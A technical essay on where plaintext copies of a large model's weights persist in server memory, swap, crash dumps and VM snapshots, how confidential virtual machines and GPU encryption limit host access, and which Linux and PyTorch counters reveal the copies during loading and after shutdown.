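The Tails project, which makes a privacy-focused version of Linux, relies on this option and tests it automatically. In the August 2026 run of Tails' *System memory erasure on shutdown* (2026), a program filled 128 MiB of memory with a known pattern inside a virtual machine with about 1.5 GB of RAM. Five seconds after the test killed the program, none of the pattern was left. In separate cases, none was left three seconds after the test unmounted a full tmpfs or an encrypted disk whose files were in the page cache. These cases correspond to the anonymous, tmpfs and page-cache copies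 of a model, although at a thousandth of the size.

Memory can be hard to release. An ordinary shutdown did not free the RAM behind Tails' writable file system, according to Tails' *Memory erasure*, so the developers had to add steps to delete the file system's contents and unmount it. Some kernel memory is still not erased. 3mdeb's *ram-wipe* (2025) describes a test of `init_on_free` with a simplified clean-up script on a virtual machine with 2 GB of RAM. After a warm reboot, the disk encryption key was gone, but text from service files and keyboard layouts remained.

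Weights can also remain in reserved huge pages, which an administrator can set aside in a pool at boot, often as memory for virtual machines. When a program releases one of these pages, the page returns to the pool, not to the kernel's general free memory. In January 2026, Linux kernel developers were still discussing whether to zero these pages on release (*Introduce a huge-page pre-zeroing mechanism*, Linux kernel mailing list). If a physical server uses the pool for its virtual machines, weights from a machine that has shut down may therefore stay there until the next machine starts, even with `init_on_free` on.

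Some virtual machines report their free pages to the host while they run, so that the host can use the RAM elsewhere. According to Tsirkin (2026), in *mm/virtio*, the host typically zeroes these pages when it reclaims them. In his example, however, the host discards the physical page and supplies a fresh zeroed one when the guest next needs it. The guest sees zeros, but the discarded page can keep its contents until the host clears or reuses it.

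### Experiments on how long freed data lasts

In *Understanding Data Lifetime via Whole System Simulation* (2004), Chow, Pfaff and colleagues at Stanford ran common programs in TaintBochs, a simulated PC that tags chosen data and follows every copy. They found passwords scattered through both program and kernel memory, and almost no attempt to remove them.

Their next paper, *Shredding Your Garbage* (Chow, Pfaff and colleagues, 2005), measured how long data lasts. For each program, the group recorded how much time passed between the first write to a piece of memory and its last use, its release and its overwriting. The averages for three of their eight programs were:

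| Program | Last read | Freed | Overwritten | Freed but never overwritten during the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mozilla (browser) | 11 s | 21 s | 40 s | 14 of 94 MB |
| Thunderbird (email) | 5 s | 10 s | 34 s | 10 of 153 MB |
| ls (lists files) | 1 s | 2 s | 65 s | 2 of 22 MB |

The averages in the "Overwritten" column leave out data that was not overwritten, so they understate how long data stayed in memory. Chow and colleagues report that the natural lifetime is commonly 10 to 100 times the minimum. For Mozilla it was under four times the minimum, but 15% of the data the browser freed was still in memory at the end.

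Researchers tested how long data stays in memory after it is released by filling memory with 20-byte stamps, releasing it and counting the remaining stamps once a day. They used a Linux desktop and a Windows desktop with 1 GB of RAM each and a Linux server with 256 MB, all in everyday use. The test program wrote 64 MB of stamps on Linux and 4 MB on Windows. Between 2 and 4 MB remained at the first count, and between 23 KB and 3 MB after 14 days. The server retained the least, with 23 KB after two weeks and 7 KB after four.

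Most of the long-lived stamps were in gaps between the kernel's own small records, in pages it had reused but not filled. A gap of a few hundred bytes holds about a hundred weights, with nothing to show where in the model they belong. Such scraps are of little use to someone trying to copy a model, but a long run of untouched free pages is a much more serious risk.

Restarting did not reliably clear memory either. On the machines the group tested, a reboot with the power on left most of RAM intact, and some laptops kept many stamps after 30 seconds without power. Servers with error-correcting memory usually initialise it at startup, which overwrites it, but firmware may skip this on a warm restart. An operator who relies on a reboot to remove weights would need to check whether that machine overwrites its memory when it restarts.

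The 2005 paper proposes secure deallocation, which clears data when a program or the kernel frees it, or within a short fixed time afterward. A modified C library zeroed memory during the call that frees it, which slowed the test programs by less than 7%. A modified kernel kept freed pages with sensitive contents in a separate pool, and a background task cleared any page that had been there for five seconds. When the kernel needed a page that it would overwrite completely, such as one for data from disk, it used a page from this pool first, which avoided a separate clearing step. Three kernel builds averaged 185 seconds with this system and 183 without.

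That 1% overhead is much lower than Potapenko's 8% for a similar task, but the two designs do different amounts of work. `init_on_free` clears every page immediately. The Stanford prototype delayed the clearing and skipped data that came from files, on the grounds that the disk held the same data. The group ignored encrypted file systems for simplicity. The prototype would therefore have left a model's page-cache copy alone, even though that copy most needs clearing when the disk is encrypted.

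Later studies on Windows found that how long data survives varies widely with the kind of memory. *The impact of Microsoft Windows pool allocation strategies on memory forensics* (Schuster, 2008) cites a 2007 experiment on Windows XP by Solomon and colleagues, in which most freed pages from ordinary programs lasted less than five minutes. *The persistence of memory* (2009) adds that long runs of pages were unlikely to last longer than five minutes even on a lightly loaded system. By contrast, Schuster could retrieve over 90% of the information about ended processes from the kernel's memory pool after 24 hours under the best conditions.

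The five-minute figure probably does not apply to Linux. Windows zeroes freed program pages while the machine is idle, which made Chow and colleagues' first stamp program fail there. Linux does not do this by default, so free pages keep their contents while the machine is idle.

Neural network data can also remain in memory after a process ends. *Memory Scraping Attack on Xilinx FPGAs* (2024) describes running an image-recognition network on a small embedded board and recovering its input image after the process had ended. The recovered data was an input rather than a set of weights, but both had been in the memory of the same process.

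### What changes with a terabyte of RAM

How soon the kernel overwrites a free page depends mainly on how much free memory there is and how quickly programs use it. Programs that take up 10 MB of previously untouched memory per second would go through 1 GB, the amount of memory in the Stanford desktops, in 100 seconds. At the same rate, they would take 33 hours to go through 1.2 TB, the amount free on a server like IBM's test machine after its caches have been dropped.

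The actual time could be far longer because Linux doesn't allocate free memory in order. It tends to reuse recently freed pages, which may still be in the processor's cache, and to use up small free blocks before splitting large ones. Releasing a 140 GB model creates many large blocks, and on a quiet server the kernel may not reuse most of them for weeks.

Heavy file reading has the opposite effect, since the page cache expands into free memory. If the operator next loads a 560 GB model, its files will overwrite roughly half of that server's free memory with other weights. The old measurements therefore can't be used to estimate how many minutes or days released data will survive on a large server. Overwriting by chance is still unpredictable there, and clearing memory at release still avoids relying on it.

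### Copies that leave RAM

Weights can also leave host memory for a disk, where they survive a power cut. What each kind of file can contain varies considerably:

| Destination | Plaintext copies it can contain | What keeps them out |
|---|---|---|
| Swap | Anonymous memory, tmpfs files, shared memory | Locking the memory; `noswap` for tmpfs; having no swap |
| Hibernation image | Any copy in use, including locked and pinned memory | The boot option `nohibernate` |
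| Process core dump | The process's anonymous memory and some mapped files | The process's dump filter, or turning core dumps off |
| Kernel crash dump | Any copy in RAM, including free pages | Filtering by page type, with gaps |
| Virtual-machine snapshot with memory | Everything in the machine's RAM, including free pages | Saving only the disk |

**Swap.** A program that locks its memory with `mlock` should do so before decrypting the weights. If the kernel has already written a page to swap, locking brings the page back into RAM but does not erase the disk copy. Encrypting swap with a random key that changes at every boot protects any copy left there, including on drives that a company later throws away. *TaintBochs testing highlights the persistence of OS memory*, a report on the Stanford work, warned that discarded corporate drives could expose at least a year's worth of data.

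**Hibernation.** A hibernating machine saves its memory to disk, usually in the swap area, and restores it at the next start. Memory locks and `noswap` don't keep data out of this saved image. The kernel leaves out free pages and tries to shrink the image by dropping cached files, so weights are most likely to be saved if they are in anonymous or pinned memory. Random-key swap prevents the machine from resuming because the key is gone. Few GPU servers need hibernation, so operators can usually turn it off.

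When a program crashes, Linux can save its memory to a file called a core dump for debugging. By default, the dump includes anonymous memory but leaves out files that the program has mapped and only read. A crash during a standard safetensors load therefore saves few weights, while a crash during eager loading can save several gigabytes per process.

A mapped file can still end up in the dump in two cases. If the program has written to a private mapping even once, the kernel saves the entire mapping. A deleted file that is still mapped as shared counts as anonymous memory, so deleting a tmpfs copy before unmapping it can add it to a dump that would otherwise omit it.

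An operator can use the `coredump_filter` setting to change which memory a process's core dump includes, and a program can exclude a buffer by marking it with `MADV_DONTDUMP`. Setting the maximum dump size to zero is less dependable because many Linux systems pass dumps to a separate program, and the kernel does not enforce the limit on those dumps. CUDA can also dump GPU memory when a GPU program fails, so a team that turns this on for debugging should exclude the GPU's main memory from the dumps.

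Chow and colleagues describe how a file-transfer server on the Solaris operating system saved its core dumps, which contained passwords, in a directory that anonymous users could download from.

**Kernel crash dumps.** When the Linux kernel crashes, a small second kernel can start in reserved memory and save the contents of RAM. The usual tool, makedumpfile, can filter pages by type. At level 31, it omits zero-filled pages, cached files, program data and free pages, which removes most plaintext weights, including those left in free pages that were never cleared. The filter may keep memory that a driver allocated for itself, because it looks like kernel data, and this may include CUDA's pinned buffers. A defender can check by loading a dummy model with a recognisable pattern in place of weights, crashing a test machine and searching the dump for the pattern.

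**Virtual-machine snapshots.** A snapshot can save the disk alone or both disk and memory. If it includes memory, it contains the guest's page cache, process memory and free pages, regardless of the guest's swap and dump settings. Enabling `init_on_free` in the guest zeroes pages as they are freed, so the snapshot records zeros for them. Virtual machines with a whole physical GPU attached often can't make memory snapshots because the hypervisor can't save the GPU's state, but this limitation doesn't apply to a machine without a GPU that only downloads or decrypts weights.

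The hypervisor's own process can crash too. In QEMU, a widely used program for running virtual machines, a core dump includes the guest's RAM by default. The setting `dump-guest-core=off` leaves it out.

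## Confidential virtual machines and the host's view of guest memory

Whoever runs the hypervisor can normally read all of a virtual machine's RAM, including weights in pages that the guest (the system inside the virtual machine) has already freed. In a confidential virtual machine, the processor encrypts the guest's memory and keeps the key from the host. The plaintext copies described so far can all still exist inside the guest, but the host can no longer read them.

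### Private and shared memory

The two main confidential virtual machine designs for servers are Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's SEV-SNP. Both give each virtual machine its own key and encrypt its data on the way from the processor to RAM. A host that tries to read the guest's private pages generally gets ciphertext under SEV-SNP, while TDX blocks the access. Software inside the guest runs as usual, so root in the guest can still read weights in the page cache, on tmpfs or in PyTorch's pinned blocks.

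This encryption prevents several of the leaks described in the previous section. A QEMU core dump or host memory snapshot contains no readable private memory. According to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), the keys exist only as long as the virtual machine does. The host therefore cannot decrypt weights left in RAM after shutdown.

By default, disks, network cards and GPUs can't read private memory either. The guest exchanges data with them through shared pages, which the host can read. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) traced these transfers on a TDX server with B200 GPUs. The kernel's shared buffer carried only disk and network traffic, while the GPU driver used its own shared buffers.

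| Memory | Type | Form of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Guest's page cache, tmpfs, anonymous and pinned memory | Private | Plaintext |
| Kernel's buffer for disk and network traffic | Shared | Whatever the guest sends or receives |
| GPU driver's transfer buffers | Shared | Ciphertext |
| Protected region of GPU memory | Closed to the host | Plaintext |

The disk buffer is the easiest to get wrong. It holds plaintext weights if the host encrypts the disk, and only ciphertext if the guest does. The same applies to swap and to any directory the host shares with the guest. A team moving an existing virtual machine to confidential hardware therefore has to check whether the guest or the host encrypts its disk.

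### From attestation to the GPU

NVIDIA has published a reference architecture, last updated in June 2026, for running a company's proprietary model on machines that a customer owns. The model provider builds the guest and sets the conditions for releasing the model key. The customer runs the host and decides what data goes in, but must not be able to read the weights.

Loading begins when the customer starts the provider's virtual machine image. The image may contain the weights as encrypted files, or the guest may fetch them after booting. During boot, the machine records cryptographic hashes of the firmware, kernel, drivers and inference server. The NVIDIA driver inside the guest also establishes session keys with the GPU, and the host never receives them.

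The next step is attestation, in which the hardware proves what it is running. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes the exchange for a Kubernetes version of the design. A program in the guest collects signed evidence from the processor and the GPU and sends it to a key-release service outside the machine. A verifier compares the evidence with values the provider has approved. If they match, the service sends the model key to the guest. Any update to the kernel or inference server changes the hashes in the evidence, so the service withholds the key until the provider approves the new ones.

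The guest then decrypts the weights in private memory, for example onto tmpfs. An ordinary loader reads them from there and can leave behind the same copies as it would on any other server.

Confidential mode differs in how it transfers weights to the GPU. The driver encrypts each piece of the weights with a session key and writes the ciphertext to a shared buffer. The GPU fetches the ciphertext by DMA, checks that nobody has altered it and decrypts it into protected GPU memory. When Asad and Grunseid copied data from a GPU back to the guest, each piece was about 517 KB. At that size, the 32 MiB example matrix would take about 65 pieces to transfer.

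There is good but incomplete evidence that the host sees only ciphertext of the weights. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, examined an H100 GPU in a confidential virtual machine. They found that the driver encrypted its commands to the GPU's controller but left most of the accompanying metadata readable. Timing could also reveal the size of some transfers. CUDA itself copies the weights. The team saw it fetch keys but could not confirm that it protects everything, because its code is closed. When Asad and Grunseid traced a copy of 8.25 GiB, they counted 8.44 GiB passing through the decryption function, so CUDA had apparently encrypted all of it.

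Confidential mode also rules out some of the loading methods in earlier sections. In its operations guide, NVIDIA (2025) lists `cudaHostRegister` as unsupported, so FlashBoot's loader, which pins existing shared memory, would probably need changes. NVIDIA also rules out GPUDirect RDMA, which gives other devices direct access to GPU memory. GPUDirect Storage depends on that access, so an operator can't use it to keep weights out of the guest's RAM.

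### How long confidential loading takes

Encrypting the transfer makes it much slower. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) reports host-to-GPU speeds on a B300 of 55.5 GB per second without confidential mode and 11.3 GB per second with it. For a B200, Asad and Grunseid reported 51.6 and 3.5 GB per second, although another of their tests reached about 10 GB per second in confidential mode. At their speeds, a 140 GB model would take between 14 and 40 seconds to reach a single B200 in confidential mode and less than 3 seconds in ordinary mode.

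The choice of loader matters even more. Yin and Wang loaded GPT-OSS-120B, which takes up 59 GiB, onto one B300 in confidential mode with several loaders:

| Loader | Time |
|---|---|
| vLLM's default safetensors loader | 287 s |
| The same with eight threads | 57 s |
| fastsafetensors | 36 s |
| Yin and Wang's loader, keeping eight GPU contexts open | 20 s |
| The same, with the contexts prepared in advance | 8.4 s |

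At 11.3 GB per second, the transfer alone would take under 6 seconds, so most of the 287 seconds came from how the default loader worked. Yin and Wang call the difference between the first and last rows a 34-fold slowdown, but both rows are from confidential mode. They give no time for the default loader in ordinary mode, so the table does not show how much time confidential mode adds to a whole load. Each figure comes from a single run.

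Yin and Wang's loader is faster because it uses several CUDA contexts, which are separate working environments on one GPU. Within one context, secure transfers run one at a time, however many threads the program uses. Asad and Grunseid found that going from one thread to sixteen cut the transfer rate from 10.2 to 5.4 GB per second. Yin and Wang reached 34 GB per second with several processes, each with its own context.

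Once the weights are on the GPU, a well-configured server loses little serving speed. Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of about 1–3%. Unmodified serving software lost 30–40% in some configurations, mostly because of small transfers and commands at every step.

Slow loading gives operators another reason to keep weights on the GPU between restarts, but this may not always work in confidential mode. CUDA's usual functions for sharing GPU memory between processes work when the virtual machine has one GPU, but NVIDIA's guide lists them as unsupported in the confidential mode for servers with eight Hopper GPUs. If vLLM's "ipc_cache" format relies on these functions, as its name suggests, it would fail in that mode.

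### GPUs that can read private memory

Blackwell GPUs can in principle do without the shared buffer. Under a standard called TDISP, the virtual machine checks the GPU's identity and then allows it to read private memory directly. Hardware at both ends of the PCIe link encrypts the traffic. The processor, firmware, driver and any PCIe switch on the path must all support this.

This would remove the encrypted copy in shared memory and much of the transfer overhead, but any plaintext copy in the guest would remain, because the GPU would still read weights that the guest had decrypted into its own RAM.

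The software was not ready in the first half of 2026. Gu and colleagues report that NVIDIA's driver 590 still used shared buffers on Hopper and Blackwell. Linux 6.19, released in February 2026, added the first support for link encryption, and more was planned for later versions. Yin and Wang treated the trusted device path as future work.

Blackwell encrypts data sent between GPUs over NVLink, but Hopper's eight-GPU mode does not. This matters for loaders such as RTP-LLM's, in which one process reads a file and broadcasts its tensors to the other GPUs.

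### Temporary files in NVIDIA's architecture

NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle* allows readable weights only in protected CPU and GPU memory. The guest may write them to its own encrypted storage if the provider's policy permits. Temporary readable files must stay in the guest's confidential temporary storage, and the guest must clean them up at shutdown. The configuration in NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* uses tmpfs for that storage.

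A server can comply with the shutdown rule and still keep the decrypted files on tmpfs for as long as it runs. NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* covers updates, key rotation and emergency shut-offs, but it sets no earlier deadline for removing them and does not mention memory dumps. The provider can address both in its own image, for example by having SGLang delete the files after loading.

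Deleting the files early may also be necessary to save memory. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* describes a test server with eight 96 GB GPUs, about 1,511 GB of usable RAM and QEMU 9.2.1. NVIDIA's operations guide warns that older versions of QEMU, apparently including this one, need twice as much host memory as the virtual machines receive. That would leave about 755 GB for guests, or about 94 GB for each of eight virtual machines with one GPU apiece, as in the validated configuration. An 80 GB model on tmpfs would exceed the default limit of half the RAM, and even with a higher limit it would take up most of the virtual machine's memory.

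If the power fails, the guest cannot run its clean-up, but the memory key is lost, which makes the tmpfs copy unreadable. Files on the guest's encrypted disk, however, stay readable to anyone who later obtains the disk key. A provider that allows such files should use a throwaway key for that volume.

### Readers inside the guest

Memory encryption does not protect against root in the guest, since the processor decrypts the memory for any software running there. NVIDIA's architecture is designed to prevent such access. The guest image contains the inference server and the few programs it needs, with remote login disabled and no root shell. Emergency access needs separate approval. The model provider is responsible for hardening the image.

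An attacker could still get in through a flaw in the inference server, a risk that NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* excludes from the architecture's protections. Attestation does not help, because it shows that the approved software started, and that software may have a flaw. An attacker who takes over the server after loading could find weights in the page cache, on tmpfs and in pinned memory. The usual clean-up is therefore still worthwhile in a confidential virtual machine, although the attacker may also be able to reach the copy on the GPU.

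Plaintext weights can also leave the guest in dumps that the guest writes itself. A crash dump that the host takes contains ciphertext, but when the guest's own kernel saves its memory, the processor decrypts each page first. If the dump goes to an unencrypted virtual disk, it passes through shared memory in plaintext and ends up where the customer can read it. The provider can disable both dumps and swap in the VM image. In NVIDIA's design, changes to policy-relevant settings alter the measured hashes, so a customer who turned dumps back on would not receive the model key.

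The key-release service also needs protection, because someone who controls its policy could approve a modified guest that copies the weights out. NVIDIA lists a compromised key-release administrator among the remaining risks.

### Attacks on the hardware

Researchers have repeatedly found ways around the isolation of both SEV-SNP and TDX. Gu and colleagues cite more than ten such studies since 2022. Some attacks manipulate the interrupts that the host sends to the guest, while others infer data from timing or performance counters. Vendors typically respond with firmware and microcode updates. Attestation evidence identifies the firmware version, so a provider can refuse to release keys to machines that lack the fixes.

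Physical attacks are harder to fix. BadRAM (2025) tampered with a memory module so that it gave the processor false information about its memory layout. AMD released a firmware update that checks for this. Battering RAM (September 2025) and TEE.fail (October 2025) used inexpensive devices placed between the processor and its memory. Battering RAM defeated SEV-SNP on servers with DDR4 memory. TEE.fail worked on newer DDR5 servers, including ones with TDX, and recovered keys that sign attestation evidence. With such a key, an attacker could make an unprotected machine look genuine and receive the model key directly.

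Intel and AMD both replied that these products are not designed to stop physical attacks of this kind. NVIDIA's position is less consistent. Nertney and Mandakolathur list protection against devices on the memory and PCIe buses as a goal and exclude only "sophisticated physical attacks". The 2026 reference architecture excludes all physical attacks.

That exclusion matters most on a customer's premises, the setting for which NVIDIA wrote the architecture, because the party that must not read the weights has the server in its own building. In a cloud data centre, the model provider can rely partly on the cloud company's guards and locked racks. ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, concludes that confidential computing cannot secure an entire system on its own. A provider that ships its most valuable weights to customers would also need some control over who can open the machines, such as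 tamper-evident cases and inspections.

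## One model followed from loading to shutdown

The amount of plaintext a server holds depends on how it loads the model, and it changes over time. The example here is a model with 70 billion parameters at 16 bits each, or 140 GB. It has the dimensions of Llama 3 70B and comes in 28 files of 5 GB. Eight separate GPUs split it by tensor parallelism, so each holds 140 ÷ 8 = 17.5 GB. The host has 2 TB of RAM and runs little besides this model.

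### Four ways to load the model

The operator could set up the server in any of these ways:

- Mapped loading: vLLM maps the safetensors files from a dm-crypt disk, using its default settings.
- Tmpfs: a helper program decrypts the model to tmpfs, vLLM maps the files there, and nobody deletes them.
- Direct I/O: a loader reads the dm-crypt disk straight into small pinned buffers, reuses them throughout the load and then releases them.
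- Mapped loading with offload: vLLM loads as in the mapped setup but also keeps 10 GiB of weights per GPU in host memory.

The size of the direct I/O buffers depends on the loader. When Yoshimura and colleagues ran fastsafetensors without GPUDirect Storage, each process used at most 16 threads, and each thread had a 160 MB buffer. Eight such processes could hold:

16 threads × 160 MB × 8 processes = 20.5 GB

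That is an upper limit. Fastsafetensors normally starts one thread per file, so 28 files might need only 28 × 160 MB = 4.5 GB. The IBM team did not use direct I/O, so the example uses only their buffer sizes. InstantTensor, which does use direct I/O, needed 4 GB of buffers for a model about five times as large.

For the offload setup, the vLLM setting applies to each GPU:

8 GPUs × 10 GiB = 80 GiB = 85.9 GB, or 61% of the model

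Each process's slice of one layer takes about 204 MiB, so 10 GiB covers 50 of the model's 80 layers. An operator would choose offloading only for small GPUs. On a 24 GB card, 17.5 GB of weights leave little room for the KV cache, and offloading reduces them to 6.8 GB. But every forward pass must then copy 10.7 GB to each GPU, which takes a third of a second at 32 GB per second.

### Plaintext at five moments

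The table shows how many GB of plaintext are in host memory, and each row continues from the one above. "Freed" means the pages have been returned to the kernel with the weights still in them, which assumes `init_on_free` is off. M marks a figure scaled from a published measurement, D one that follows from documented behaviour, and A one that rests on an assumption.

| Moment | Mapped loading | Tmpfs | Direct I/O | Mapped loading with offload |
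|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway through loading | 70 (M) | 140 (D) | up to 20.5 (D) | about 139 (A) |
| First request | 140 (M) | 140 (D) | up to 20.5, freed (A) | 226 (D) |
| A day later | 140 (A) | 140 (D) | up to 20.5, freed (A) | 226 (A) |
| After the process exits | 140 (D) | 140 (D) | up to 20.5, freed (A) | 140, plus up to 86 freed (D) |
| After a reboot | 0 (A) | 0 (A) | 0 (A) | 0 (A) |

The figures exclude the driver's staging buffers, which probably total about 32 MB, and the short-lived slices that processes copy during loading, which should total no more than about 2 GB at any one time.

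Only two entries have a measurement behind them, and both come from IBM's recording of Llama-70B, which ended with the first response.

The figure for mapped loading a day later assumes that other programs on the server read and write little file data. Loading leaves about 1,860 GB of RAM for everything else. To fill that in a day, other programs would have to read or write new file data at an average of 1,860 GB ÷ 86,400 s = 21.5 MB per second. A server that only writes logs will stay far below that rate, but one that downloads a few large models might reach it, and the kernel could then start evicting the weights. If the weights were on tmpfs, the same downloads would not displace them.

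The tmpfs column starts at 140 GB because the helper decrypts every file before vLLM starts, and it stays at 140 GB until the reboot because nobody deletes the files.

The midpoint figure in the offload column assumes that vLLM offloads the earliest layers and that the files follow layer order. After 40 layers, the page cache holds 70 GB and pinned memory holds another 68.5 GB (40 × 204 MiB × 8), so the host has two copies of nearly every weight loaded so far.

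The kernel does not always reclaim pinned memory when a process exits. A bug report by vlovich (2024), *Memory leak of pinned pages in "low memory conditions"*, describes memory use rising after each run of llama.cpp on Linux 6.11, although no process was using the memory. Despite the report's title, the machine had 64 GiB of RAM and llama.cpp used at most about 16 GiB. A proposed patch fixed the leak on that kernel. If the offload setup leaked all 86 GB at each exit, those weights would stay in allocated pages until a reboot. `init_on_free` would not clear them because the kernel would never have freed them. The server would run out of RAM after about 21 restarts.

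The zeros in the last row assume that the firmware overwrites RAM at startup, a step it may skip on a warm restart. They also apply only until the model is loaded again. If the server loads it automatically at boot, mapped loading puts 140 GB back in the page cache within about a minute.

### Checking the page cache file by file

An operator can replace most of these assumptions with readings from their own server. The most specific tool is `fincore`, which reports how much of a given file is in the page cache. Its `--recursive` option covers a whole model directory, and `--total` adds up the results. If the model is fully cached, the total should be 140 GB, or about 34 million pages.

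The output of `fincore` depends on the permissions of the account that runs it. The tool uses the `cachestat` system call on recent systems and falls back to `mincore` on older ones. According to *fincore(1)*, if the user has no write permission for the file, `cachestat` returns an error, while `mincore` returns false data showing every page in memory, as a security measure. A monitoring account with read-only access could therefore report 140 GB of cached weights on a server that has none, and an operator might conclude that dropping the cache had failed. Running `fincore` as root avoids this. The `--cachestat` option also helps, because it makes the tool fail when `cachestat` is unavailable. Since the default output may change between versions, a script should name the columns it needs.

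The `cachestat` call, available since Linux 6.5, also counts pages evicted from the cache, which helps in testing a direct I/O setup. If many pages of the weight files are cached or evicted after a trial load, something read the files through the page cache, perhaps because the kernel silently fell back to ordinary reads. Pages that an operator dropped deliberately may not appear as evicted, so the test should come before any clean-up. According to *cachestat(2)*, the counts can be slightly out of date, and the call doesn't support hugetlbfs, a file system that uses reserved huge pages.

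The `cachestat` command described in ManKier's *bcc-cachestat* is a different tool with the same name. It prints how often programs find data in the page cache, summed over the whole machine. It does not show which files are cached, so an operator can't use it to check whether the weights are there.

Per-file checks also require knowing which files to check. They miss a second copy of the model in another directory, a deleted file that a process still has open, and any cache the physical server keeps outside a virtual machine. They also miss weights in anonymous or pinned memory, which are not in a named file.

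### System-wide memory counters

Linux reports memory totals for the whole machine in `/proc/meminfo`. *The /proc Filesystem*, in the Linux kernel documentation, says the `Cached` line covers the page cache, including tmpfs and shared memory. The manual page *proc_meminfo(5)* describes the line only as a cache for files read from disk. Dropping the cache does not clear weights on tmpfs, though someone relying on the manual page might expect it to.

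`Shmem` counts tmpfs files and shared memory, which `Cached` also includes, so `Cached` minus `Shmem` gives a rough figure for ordinary cached files. Neither line distinguishes weights from other data or plaintext from ciphertext. In the tmpfs setup, the helper may leave 140 GB of encrypted files in the page cache after reading them. `Cached` would then show 280 GB, half of it harmless ciphertext.

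`Mlocked` counts memory that programs lock with the `mlock` call, as llama.cpp does in its two `mlock` modes, but CUDA appears to pin memory in another way. In *Pinned memory limit*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum from the time of CUDA 6.5 and 7.5, a user set the limit on locked memory to 64 KB. An attempt to lock 400 MB with `mlock` failed at once, but CUDA still pinned about 4 GB. The Linux kernel documentation's *Unevictable LRU Infrastructure* adds that the kernel skips some device mappings when it marks memory as locked, because their pages are already pinned. The offload setup could therefore have 86 GB of weights in pinned memory while `Mlocked` is zero.

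A trace in the same thread showed CUDA creating shared anonymous mappings, which `Shmem` counts. If current drivers still work that way, pinned weights would appear under `Shmem` and look like files left behind in a tmpfs. No more recent source resolves this, so it's worth pinning a 10 GB dummy buffer on a test machine and watching which lines rise.

The `Unevictable` line includes memory that `Mlocked` does not, such as tmpfs files on a `noswap` mount. If the tmpfs setup uses `noswap`, `Unevictable` should rise by 140 GB while `Mlocked` stays the same.

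Many dashboards show `MemAvailable`, which is a poor guide to whether weights remain in memory. It estimates how much memory new programs could use and counts most of the ordinary page cache as available. Mapped loading can therefore put 140 GB of plaintext in RAM with little change in `MemAvailable`. Storing the model in tmpfs lowers it by about the size of the model.

### PyTorch's pinned-memory statistics

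`torch.cuda.host_memory_stats()` is the most precise check for memory that PyTorch pins. The relevant figure is `allocated_bytes`, which includes blocks PyTorch keeps after use. The function covers only the process that calls it, so an operator needs readings from all eight of vLLM's worker processes.

According to PyTorch's *torch.cuda.memory.host_memory_stats*, `allocated_bytes` counts rounded block sizes, so it can exceed the amount of weight data. In the offload setup, a process's slice of one layer consists mainly of tensors of 112, 56, 20 and 16 MiB. These 204 MiB of weights need blocks of 128, 64, 32 and 16 MiB, which total 240 MiB. The 80 GiB of offloaded weights should therefore appear as about 94 GiB (101 GB). If a direct I/O loader pinned its 128 buffers of 160 MB through PyTorch, each would take a 256 MiB block, and `allocated_bytes` would be 32 GiB (34.4 GB) for at most 20.5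 GB of weights.

The same function reports the time spent pinning and releasing memory, in microseconds. An operator can use these times to work out how much emptying the pinned cache would slow the next load or sleep.

These statistics omit the driver's staging buffer and any memory that a program pins by calling CUDA itself. ezyang also notes that Linux doesn't count pinned memory for each process. For the whole machine, `/proc/vmstat` counts how many pins the kernel has acquired and released. vlovich found a large gap between these two counters on the leaking system. A gap is normal while a model is running, but one that grows with every restart suggests that pages remain pinned after shutdown.

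The next table gives the readings, in GB, to expect a day after loading. It leaves out the rest of the system and vLLM's input buffers.

| Setup | `fincore` on the readable weight files | `Cached` | `Shmem` | `Mlocked` | PyTorch `allocated_bytes`, eight processes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mapped loading | 140 | 140 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tmpfs | 140 | 140–280 | 140 | 0 | 0 |
| Direct I/O | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
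| Mapped loading with offload | 140 | 140–241 | 0–101 | probably 0 | about 101 |

### Weights in free memory

The weights may still be in RAM even though the direct I/O row shows only zeros. The released buffers are now part of `MemFree`, which counts free pages whatever they contain. Similarly, when an operator drops the cache in the mapped setup, `fincore` falls to zero and `MemFree` rises by 140 GB, but without `init_on_free` nearly all of the weights may still be in RAM.

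Freed data has occasionally reached ordinary users too. *CVE-2011-0636*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, describes a flaw in the Linux drivers for CUDA 3.2. Their functions for allocating pinned memory did not clear it first, so a local user could receive pages containing fragments of other people's files. The flaw is old, but it shows why operators should not assume that free memory has been cleared.

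None of these counters shows what free pages contain, but the operator can confirm that `init_on_free` is on. The dummy-model test for crash dumps also works here if the dump includes free pages.

### Comparing exposure and restart time

Suppose someone obtains a dump of the host's entire RAM from a random moment in a month of serving. With mapped loading or tmpfs, the dump would contain a complete copy of the model. With offload, it would contain a complete copy and a second copy of 50 layers. With direct I/O, it would contain at most 15% of the weights, left over in free pages, and less as other programs reuse those pages. Root could still see every weight during the load.

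Clean-up narrows these differences. Dropping the cached files or deleting the tmpfs copy leaves no weights in allocated memory, apart from small remnants in buffers. But up to 140 GB of weights can remain in free pages, compared with 20.5 GB for direct I/O, so `init_on_free` matters more in the mapped and tmpfs setups. In the offload setup, 86 GB must stay in host memory while the model runs.

To protect the weights from root, the operator also has to make the readable files unavailable. In the three setups that use dm-crypt, root can open these files until the operator closes the volume. On tmpfs, deleting the files also removes their copy in RAM. So a tmpfs server whose operator deletes the files promptly can be better protected than a server that uses direct I/O but leaves its disk unlocked.

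Restart times are harder to estimate because no published test covers all four setups. The FlashBoot tests of an 805 GB model provide a consistent set of speeds. The standard loader managed 6.9 GB per second from disk and 12 GB per second from RAM, and InstantTensor managed 11 GB per second from disk. Applied to 140 GB, those speeds give the following times for loading the weights:

| Setup | Files still in RAM | After clean-up or a reboot |
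|---|---|---|
| Mapped loading | 12 s | 20 s |
| Tmpfs | 12 s | 37 s |
| Direct I/O | not applicable | 13 s |
| Mapped loading with offload | 15–42 s | 24–51 s |

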